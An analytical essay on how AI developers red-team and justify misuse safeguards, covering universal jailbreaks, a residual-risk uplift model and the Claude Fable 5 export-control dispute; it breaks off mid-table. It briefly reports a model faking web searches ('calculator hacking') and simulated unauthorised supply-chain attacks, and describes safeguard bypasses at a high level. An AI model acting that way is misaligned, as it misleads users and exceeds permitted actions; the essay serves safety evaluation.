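OpenAI gave four private organisations grey-box access to GPT-6 Astra, including feedback on which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the testers found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to elicit behaviour that the policies are meant to block while leaving the model able to do the task. For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI used ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development, to check whether the model was still capable.

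These criteria are sensible, because a jailbreak that ruins the model's abilities isn't much use. But they make it hard to compare Astra with GPT-5.6, the earlier model. An attack on GPT-5.6 passed the first check if it produced forbidden answers to several examples, and OpenAI then ran it on longer tests. Astra's private testers may have found many attacks that would have passed that first check, or none.

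OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations. The testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which probably helped. The private organisations either didn't find these weaknesses or didn't count them, so their null result calls for caution.

Astra is probably still more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. In an internal test of the models without classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber jailbreak prompts and Sol refused 59.0%. For the most severe biology prompts, Astra refused 98.2% and Sol refused 10.3%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol because OpenAI's attack programs generated the prompts to break earlier models. But half of the prompts came from a program that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data, so Astra's results don't only reflect attacks it saw in training.

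On SecureBio's test of plain requests, with safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. Astra also answered fewer of the harmless requests (95.3%, down from 99% for Sol), so part of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to refuse in general.

The card's section on red teaming has no equivalent of the UK institute's result for GPT-5.6. The institute may still have tested Astra's misuse safeguards, but the evaluation it published on 28 September 2026 measured how often Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations.

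### What the published results leave out

Most of these tests produced a clear headline and very little of the information needed to interpret it:

| Test | Time to a universal jailbreak | Failed attacks | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, GPT-5, biology | Not stated | Not stated | Prototypes that OpenAI kept repairing |
| FAR.AI, GPT-5, several kinds of weapon | Not stated | Not stated | Before release and before a repair |
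| UK institute, GPT-5.5, cyber | Six hours | Not stated | Final safeguards not verified |
| UK institute, GPT-5.6, cyber | Often within hours | Not stated | Several versions, with further repairs by launch |
| FAR.AI, GPT-5.6 Sol, five domains | None found | All 1,500 combinations | The public model, through the developer interface |
| Four private organisations, GPT-6 Astra | None qualified | Not stated | A testing interface |

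Unreported failures make results harder to interpret even when the testers succeed. The six hours for GPT-5.5 could be all the time the institute's team spent, or only the time spent on the attack that worked.

Developers have some reason to keep the details of failed attacks private, since a list of them would save attackers time. That reason doesn't apply to the number of hours and people involved in the testing. OpenAI has said that it and its partners spent more than 5,000 hours on three other campaigns to test its biological safeguards, so it could also publish the hours behind the institute's findings.

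The version problem arises because developers keep repairing a system until the day of release. The last round of testing then examines safeguards that the developer is about to change, and the fix may contain a fault, as the GPT-5.5 configuration did. The institute could solve this with little effort by trying its saved jailbreaks, and a few new variants of each, on the public product during launch week. It could publish how many still worked without revealing any of them.

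## How is the remaining risk estimated?

The UK institute needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. To estimate how much harm to expect, OpenAI would also need to know how many people would make the effort, how often they would succeed, and how much damage each success would do. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues combines these into an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The developer then compares the estimate with a threshold, *T*, such as a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage per year.

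### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

The method has five steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests. The set covers each stage of the path to harm, in roughly the proportions that a real attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see these requests, so it can't train against them. If the real questions are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use milder substitutes, but it must justify them, for example by showing that it trains its safeguards to refuse both equally thoroughly.
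2. Red teamers try to get answers, and the developer draws an evasion cost curve for each of them, which plots requests fulfilled against time spent getting past the safeguards.
3. The developer adds the time that account bans would have cost, which it measures in a separate test.
4. It combines the curves, extends them beyond the end of the test, and puts the result into an "uplift model" that estimates the expected damage per year.
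5. It compares this estimate with *T* and releases the assistant only if the estimate is lower.

Extending the curves is risky, because a universal jailbreak can make a nearly flat curve rise sharply in a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore think continuous testing is generally better than a single test followed by a long extrapolation.

An uplift model may be unnecessary when the test results are extreme. If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the assistant's help would save, an attacker has little reason to bother.

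### The uplift model

The expected damage per year is:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) is the distribution of how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. Experts estimate each term, with help from capability tests.

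Safeguards enter the model as a delay. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded assistant makes *Q* requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes *E*(*r*) days in total, the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

*p* with safeguards, at time *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) = *p* without safeguards, at time *r*/*Q*

The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

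Suppose, as an invented example, that ten people start an attempt each year and each success causes $1,000 million of damage. An attempt has a 5% chance of success if the person spends the necessary time, *t* days, and no chance if they stop earlier. The time people will spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share who last at least *t* days is e^(−*t*/30). The annual risk in millions of dollars is then 10 × 1,000 × 0.05 × e^(−*t*/30).

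An attacker who needs 60 answers and gets two a day from an unguarded assistant takes 30 days to collect them. The safeguards add one day per answer, which lengthens the process by 60 days.

| | Days needed | Attackers who last that long | Risk per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 0.7% | $3 million | |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 37% | $184 million | $181 million |
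| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 5% | $25 million | $22 million |

The safeguards remove about 88% of the uplift, even though attackers can still get answers to every request in the set. Risk can therefore fall substantially even when the attack success rate is 100%, if each success takes long enough.

The developer can also work backwards from the threshold. If *T* is $50 million of uplift per year, the safeguards must add at least about 37 days. This gives red teamers a pass mark, which most published tests lack.

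The paper has a misprint in Equation 2, which gives the risk with no assistant. The equation uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant. Anyone reproducing the estimate with the equation as printed would get an uplift of minus $159 million in the example, which would imply that releasing the assistant prevents attacks.

### When a universal jailbreak appears after release

If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes no time to use, the 60-day delay disappears and the uplift eventually returns to $181 million. An estimate made before release can't rule this out, so Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing for as long as the assistant is available. If a test predicts that the risk will exceed *T*, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

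The paper calls the month arbitrary but checks it with a simulation. In the simulation, attackers start at random times, and the safeguards fail completely at some point. The risk doesn't reach its new level immediately, because a novice still has weeks of work to do. Attackers who have already started keep their progress and continue at the faster pace possible without safeguards. With the paper's parameters, the risk takes three months to exceed *T*.

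The three months begin when the jailbreak appears, but the one-month correction period begins only when the developer recognises the danger, so the developer has about two months to notice it. Planted attacks could test whether its monitoring is fast enough.

The three-month delay also depends heavily on the parameters. In the invented example, there would be no delay. Once the safeguards were lost, people who had already started would work three times as fast, so successes would immediately become three times as frequent. The risk would jump from $25 million to about $75 million a year, above the $50 million threshold.

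If the developer shut off access after a month, the extra expected damage would be only about $18 million, so the uplift for the whole year would stay below $50 million. Whether the developer had exceeded its threshold depends on whether *T* limits the rate on each day or the total for the year. Clymer and colleagues' simulation uses the daily rate, scaled up to a year, and a developer that adopts their method should state this in its policy.

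The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt an attack. That seems optimistic for a jailbreak that is widely shared on social media. On the other hand, the published pseudo-code seems to double-count progress made before the jailbreak, which would make the estimated risk rise too quickly and the delay look too short.

The safety case also includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place. As evidence, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's commitments and the lack of outsiders who are likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. But the developer itself can also leave them off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. A test of the public product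 wouldn't have found this gap. Contractors are presumably a much smaller group than the public, and the gap doesn't mean that any of them sought a weapon.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published during that period, in February, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed the classifiers among the main protections. A safety case should therefore include a regular check of which traffic the safeguards actually cover.

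### Testing the six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. The table gives one way each assumption could instead lead the model to understate the risk, and how that would change the $22 million estimate.

| Assumption | Possible failure | Uplift with safeguards |
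|---|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | A few lucky answers let attackers finish in ten days | $355 million |
| The number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year | The assistant's release doubles the number | $46 million |
| Attempts are independent | In one year out of ten, every attacker has the same universal jailbreak | $37 million on average |
| The assistant affects only the time needed | It also doubles the chance of success for people who finish | $46 million |
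| Attackers make the same requests in the same order | They find 40 of the 60 answers in textbooks, just as quickly, and need only 20 days of evasion | $91 million |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests a day | They make four a day instead of two | $38 million |

The assumption that time is the only barrier can fail, for instance when an attacker buys a working jailbreak that took someone else weeks to find. In the example, that would raise buyers' uplift to the level without safeguards. Timm and colleagues measure evasion cost in dollars instead of time, which suits these attackers better, but nobody has a reliable rate for converting between the two.

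The model can also overestimate the risk, because it leaves out two effects. Getting past the safeguards may make the answers less accurate, and if that halves the chance of success, the uplift in the example falls to about $9 million. Fear of arrest could also stop people who would willingly have spent another month on the problem.

The assumption that attackers don't change their requests is probably the least realistic. People who are refused will ask a different question, skip a step, or change the plan. An attacker needs only one route and will prefer the easiest. Clymer and colleagues accept that it is hard to list every route when a threat has many, so they suggest testing an especially easy form of harm, or one especially close to legitimate work. If testers can't get help with that, they probably can't get help with anything else in the category. This approach is good, but it depends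 on experts correctly identifying the easiest case.

The estimate is also very sensitive to *f*(*t*), the time attackers are willing to spend. If the mean is 60 days instead of 30, the uplift in the example rises from $22 million to $71 million. Very few people have attempted attacks of this kind, so there is little evidence for choosing between these figures.

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model" and recommend treating a safety case with caution if it depends on the model's details. Choosing cautious values for every input creates another problem, because the model multiplies them together. A developer that doubles its estimates of attempts, damage and the chance of success will get a result eight times as high. In the example, that would turn a comfortable pass into a failure by a wide margin.

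### Shared jailbreaks and fast attacks

The average is also misleading when attempts depend on the same jailbreak. The $37 million in the table averages nine years at $22 million and one at $181 million. A threshold for expected damage treats this the same as $37 million every year, although hospitals or emergency services might cope much better with steady damage.

Averaging the evasion time first would understate the risk. If evasion takes 60 days in nine years out of ten and zero days in the tenth, the mean is 54 days, which gives an uplift of only $27 million. The correct method is to calculate the risk for each case and then average the risks. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by treating *E*(*r*) as a probability distribution.

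Fast attacks are a more basic problem because they can be over long before the one-month correction period ends. Clymer and colleagues leave them as an open question, which excludes much of cyber misuse from their argument.

A different kind of model may suit cyberattacks better. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), an attacker and a defender race to find a software flaw, and the attacker decides how hard to search after seeing how much the defender invests. The attacker's best choice is not to search at all when:

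*v* × *r* / (*μ* × *m*) ≤ *c*

Here *v* is the value of a successful attack, *r* is how productive the attacker's search is, *m* is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, *μ* is the rate at which the defender repairs them, and *c* is the cost of searching. If the value of an attack doubles, the defender must therefore repair flaws twice as fast, all else equal. Better defences can initially make an active attacker search harder, but they never raise the chance of a successful attack.

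This model is about software flaws, but the same reasoning could apply to people hunting for jailbreaks. If so, *f*(*t*) isn't fixed, because criminals who expect a jailbreak to stop working within a day may not start searching. Rapid patching could therefore prevent attempts as well as interrupt them. This applies best to attackers who want money, and much less to someone determined to cause harm.

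### Which baseline should the developer use?

The uplift also depends on what attackers would do without the assistant. Suppose a free, unguarded model cuts the time needed from 150 days to 70. The risk without the developer's assistant is then $48 million a year instead of $3 million. The guarded assistant, with which the work takes 90 days, adds nothing for attackers who use only one of the two models. But if attackers can finish in 50 days by using the guarded assistant for the hardest questions and the free model for the rest, the risk rises to $94 million. The uplift is then $46 million, and comparing the two models separately would miss it.

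*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that used Kimi K3, an available open-weight model, as the baseline. Novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Kimi K3 or an early version of Beam, without knowing which, and an expert graded their plans. Because the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, Beam's developer concluded only that neither model offers material uplift to novices. Even that seems too strong, because a small, noisy trial can easily miss a real effect. Comparing Beam with an available model was sensible, though, because releasing Beam could add risk only by giving people help they couldn't already get.

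When developers measure added risk against a baseline of competitors' models, every developer can report almost none, as with the severity scales for jailbreaks. To address this, Anthropic's February report assesses both the "marginal" risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and the risk across the whole industry if every developer had similar models and safeguards. The marginal risk is more relevant to whether one company's release makes things worse, and the industry-wide risk is more relevant to what a government should allow.

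### What ordinary traffic can show

A developer can also use real conversations to estimate how often a new model will give bad answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's method, called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes conversations with an existing model, keeps everything up to one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader counts the replies that break the rules. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

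The researchers studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When a problem's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the types of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

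Predicting the exact rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates hadn't changed since the previous model. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to fix.

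Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used the method to forecast, for example, that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It also forecast that the average rate across categories would stay about the same. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2. However, OpenAI had changed its method so much that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. This is a significant gap because the main advantage of a forecast is that someone can check it later.

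Deployment simulation is useful for common problems but gives a developer very little information about rare attacks. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. The method also tests one reply at a time, so it can't show what happens when an attacker reads a refusal and tries something else. The ChatGPT study by Williams and colleagues excluded the developer interface, Codex, business accounts and temporary chats, some of which a serious attacker might well prefer.

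Independent researchers can run a less accurate version of this method on WildChat's public conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The public version could help them compare companies, but like the private version, it can miss rare attacks.

Monitoring real misuse can provide some numbers that a simulation can't, such as the number of attempts, *a*. If a developer detects four serious attempts in a year and its monitors catch 40% of planted attacks, a rough estimate of the total is ten attempts. Monitoring records could also show how long people kept trying before they gave up, which is direct evidence about *f*(*t*). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) can't provide either figure because it describes only selected cases.

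### Models of the whole path to harm

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how AI changes every part of a cyberattack. They built nine models of attacks ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

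The researchers first estimated what these factors would be without AI, using past cases and threat reports. Nine human experts then estimated how AI would change the factors for one type of ransomware attack, given its scores on two hacking benchmarks. Language models acting as experts made the estimates for all nine scenarios. Finally, the researchers repeatedly sampled at random from the estimates to get a range for the total risk.

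AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and none of the four factors was consistently the most important. This is a problem for Clymer and colleagues' simpler model, in which the assistant can change only the chance of success after a given time. An assistant that also attracted more criminals or helped them choose richer victims would add risk that their model leaves out.

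Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the disagreements between estimators show why. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts sometimes estimated an increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. In two scenarios, AI seemed to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. The risk models are based on what AI can do and don't measure how much safeguards slow an attacker down, so a developer would still need evasion cost curves to estimate the remaining risk from these results.

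A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), discusses limits on expected annual damage, such as $1 billion. Such a limit makes more sense than one on a benchmark score, because it applies to the harm itself. But when estimates differ by a factor of ten, the same system could pass easily or fail badly depending on who the developer asks for an estimate.

For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also multiplies attempts, success and harm, but splits success into a series of stages. This makes it easier to see where advice stops helping. Suppose an attack has five stages, each with a 50% chance of success, so the whole attack has about a 3% chance. If AI raises three of the stages to 90%, the total rises to 18%. But if one of the other stages is physical work with a 5% chance of success, the total cannot exceed 5%, however good the advice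 is.

The paper also points out that cyber experts can use decades of incident records, while experts on biological attacks mostly have to reason about events that haven't happened. Two attempts to do this produced fairly similar results:

| | Event | Annual risk before | Annual risk with more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | An epidemic that a lone attacker causes | 0.15% | 1.0% |
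| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | A human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The first estimate comes from a simple model that uses historical cases and expert judgement. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. This adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people. The second estimate is the median forecast of 46 experts, who considered several hypothetical AI abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The two estimates are similar, but this is only mildly reassuring because they cover different events and both rely heavily on expert judgement.

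If safeguards removed 90% of the increase in the second estimate, they would leave an added risk of 0.12 percentage points a year. With at least 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that is at least 120 expected deaths a year. Whether this is acceptable depends on *T*, but safeguards could work very well and still leave a serious risk.

Better laboratory skills may raise the risk less than proportionally. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a randomised trial of how access to AI affects people's laboratory work. They predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, multiplying *p*(*t*) by five at every point would multiply the risk by five. The forecasters may have thought that other barriers,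 such as the difficulty of obtaining materials or the lack of any desire to kill people, would still prevent most attacks. They may also have counted outbreaks that novices don't cause, such as those from laboratory accidents, which helping novices wouldn't make more common.

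## Have developers shown that their safeguards are sufficient?

Under Clymer and colleagues' method, a developer would compare estimated yearly damage with a threshold before releasing a model. No leading developer appears to have published such a comparison for a real product. Instead, companies set a standard in words, gather evidence, and have senior people decide whether the evidence meets it. Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the wording of these standards.

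### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its report on the decision, Anthropic said that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached this threshold, and that it was activating the protections as a precaution.

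Under the policy's standard for red teaming, attackers with realistic access and resources had to be highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools. This is better than most such standards because it specifies a kind of attacker and a baseline. But it doesn't quantify "highly unlikely", "consistently" or "greatly", so two people could reach opposite conclusions from the same bounty results.

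Anthropic also limited its claim. It designed the protections to prevent long, end-to-end help with weapons, and said they weren't meant to stop narrow bypasses or hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. This made the claim clearer and easier to defend, but the claim doesn't cover an attacker who patiently collects narrow bypasses one at a time.

Anthropic's policy gave the decision to its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. Outsiders had little evidence for checking their judgement, because a bounty on the new classifiers was still under way. In January 2026, Anthropic published what were probably the bounty's results, including four universal jailbreaks of a design with separate input and output classifiers.

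*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers found universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's specific defences. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic says these findings helped it improve its filters. That is a good reason to invite testers, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards were sufficient before the improvements. To show that they were, Anthropic would have to argue that realistic attackers couldn't have done the same, or that it would have caught them first.

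### OpenAI's claim for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a High-capability model. The 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, but it doesn't specify an acceptable probability. For an event that would kill 5,000 people, one reviewer might accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, or five expected deaths a year, while another might insist on 1 in 100,000, or 0.05 expected deaths a year. Both could honestly say that the company had sufficiently minimized the risk.

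OpenAI doesn't give "sufficiently minimize" a number in its public case for GPT-5.6 either. The case has roughly five steps:

1. The models are High but not Critical in cybersecurity. Sol and Terra can find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but in tests they couldn't carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish on well-protected targets.
2. Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and the likely attackers also lack skills, staff time, hardware or money.
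3. The safeguards put barriers throughout that chain.
4. Some universal jailbreaks probably exist, but finding one takes considerable time and effort.
5. Monitoring, account enforcement and a rapid response team deal with the jailbreaks that people do find.

The fourth step is the weakest. OpenAI's main evidence for it is an automated search for jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 chip-hours. That is about 80 years on a single chip, or roughly $1 million at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour. This is a serious effort, but OpenAI reports only how well the best jailbreak worked, not how many the search found or how soon. The UK institute's experts often needed only hours to find one.

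Their jailbreaks also weaken the third step. Some kept working through long tasks, so an attacker wouldn't need a new bypass at each stage. OpenAI replies that real attackers lack the testers' grey-box access, and that it worked to block the specific jailbreaks the testers reported. Both points are fair, but the institute expected to find more jailbreaks. OpenAI's case on cyber therefore relies heavily on the limits of the model's ability and on catching attackers in time. OpenAI gives no detection times or ban rates to show that it can catch them in time.

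OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighed the known jailbreaks against the rest of the evidence. It may have applied a rule, such as a minimum number of hours an outsider would need to get past the safeguards, or it may have made a general judgement.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI also argues that broad access is currently a net positive because the models help defenders more than attackers. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a model, but it could be true even if the remaining risk were large, so it doesn't show that the safeguards have minimized the risk. Readers can't tell how much it affected the decision.

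The full evidence is in an internal Safeguards Report. OpenAI says the report informed its internal Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the company's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for general release. The public summary leaves out details that might help attackers. It makes sense to keep secret the prompts that defeat the safeguards, but publishing the pass mark would help attackers very little and would let outsiders judge whether the evidence met it.

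OpenAI has given selected third parties more detail about biology. To prepare for a future model at the Critical level, it developed four scenarios involving novel biological threats, and sharing them led to six new test tasks. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red teamers wrote for them. This early result is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say what percentage would be enough.

### GPT-6 Astra

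The first step of the GPT-5.6 argument can't be used for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be sufficient. A claim that Astra's safeguards are sufficient therefore needs much stronger evidence than the same claim about GPT-5.6.

The public evidence is stronger for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol in one respect, because an attacker who gets past the outer layers of safeguards should meet more resistance from the model itself. The outside evidence is harder to assess, since private testers reported no qualifying jailbreak but OpenAI's own testers found new jailbreaks, which the company then mitigated. The UK institute has not published a result on Astra's misuse safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers who repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's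 safeguards would have failed this time.

### Google, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the safety-case approach. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Outsiders mostly see summaries, though, and the framework doesn't specify how difficult a jailbreak must be.

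xAI did set a number. Its risk management framework of August 2025 accepts a model for release if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. A clear pass mark is welcome, but this one is too easy. A model that answers 4% of the time would pass, and if tries were independent, someone who repeated a query 50 times would have an 87% chance of getting an answer. The threshold also ignores what the attacker does with a working jailbreak. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 by combining known techniques, which is a much better guide to its safeguards than the answer rate.

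Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company doesn't release a model it rates as high risk until mitigations reduce the risk to "moderate". The framework doesn't specify how well those mitigations must resist attack. This omission matters most for open-weight releases, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusal training.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government effectively rejected Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and its launch post called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use, but with much stronger safeguards. Less than three months before the release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought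 no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model this disruptive.

Anthropic's evidence was thousands of hours of red teaming by its own staff, the US government, the UK institute and private organisations, none of whom found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later said it aimed to make the risks from Fable comparable to those of models already on the market. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks.

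The US think tank CNAS (2026) gives reasons why the lack of a universal jailbreak was less reassuring than it sounded. Testers of Anthropic's classifiers had continued to find narrower jailbreaks, and in February the UK institute had developed a new automated method for attacking closed models, whose internal parameters attackers can't see.

Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials about the bypass his researchers had found (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). After several calls the next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned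 of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

News agencies that saw the letter described its reasons differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would deploy the models. Lutnick probably named a danger without giving evidence for it, which would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked specific details.

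The two sides disagreed about almost everything else:

| Question | US officials | Anthropic or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass unlock? | The full cyber abilities of Mythos | A few minor, already known vulnerabilities and one exploit demonstration |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, its chief executive refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | No, officials gave no details in the first call and asked it to withdraw the model within 90 minutes |
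| Had the government approved the release? | The company didn't meet expectations set before the release | The government tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment |

Officials' strongest claim, reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, is that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to everything Mythos could do in cyber. If that is true, Anthropic's main safeguard failed badly. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) instead described the problem as a jailbreak of Mythos itself, which would be less surprising because Mythos had fewer safeguards.

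Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, since even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report weren't dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique couldn't have produced more dangerous ones. To settle that, someone would need to test the technique on a range of attacks that Mythos can complete and weaker models can't, and neither side published such a test.

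Most outside experts who spoke publicly seem to have agreed with Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop reports that some experts saw no demonstration that anyone had reached the capabilities that worried officials. On the public evidence, they were probably right, and the bypass was minor.

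The government may have had other evidence. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The report didn't establish the basis for that suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The legal basis was also unclear. Reuters reports that Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a power that an export control expert said the Commerce Department had never used. Other specialists doubted that it applied, because customers use these models remotely and the company doesn't usually export them. On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office asked in its *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the public notice process the law requires.

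### The terms of return

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed.

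The reported terms don't specify how serious a jailbreak would have to be for that to happen. The government could therefore react the same way to another narrow bypass, or ignore a much worse one.

The classifier that Anthropic added to block the reported technique also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's researchers thought highly of the old safeguards, which had just failed to satisfy the Commerce Department, where CAISI is based. Outsiders can't check this because CAISI's results aren't public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had recently told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

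As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell it about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for its tests. This could improve outside verification considerably. But Reuters' source says the government had already tested Fable 5 before launch, so early access alone may not prevent another dispute. The two sides also need to agree in advance on which results would stop a release.

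The episode also affected OpenAI, which initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the government's request. Both the government and the Safety Advisory Group therefore had influence over the launch. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he didn't like the government picking the customers.

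Anthropic has since changed what the safeguards are supposed to block. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the updated model can be used to discover software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. The change fits Anthropic's view that the original finding was minor, but it also means a tester who repeated most of Amazon's work on Fable 5.1 might no longer count it as a bypass.

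Monitoring also differs for Fable 5.1. The original case for Fable 5 relied partly on 30 days of stored data, but eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data retention until Anthropic introduces a planned option for enterprise customers to store data in systems they control. Eligible customers are presumably more trustworthy than the public, but someone who stole one of their accounts might be harder to investigate. Anthropic should test whether it can still detect a planted attack in those accounts.

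### The claims compared

| Claim | Stated threshold | Adversary | Effort reported | Outside verification | Condition for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
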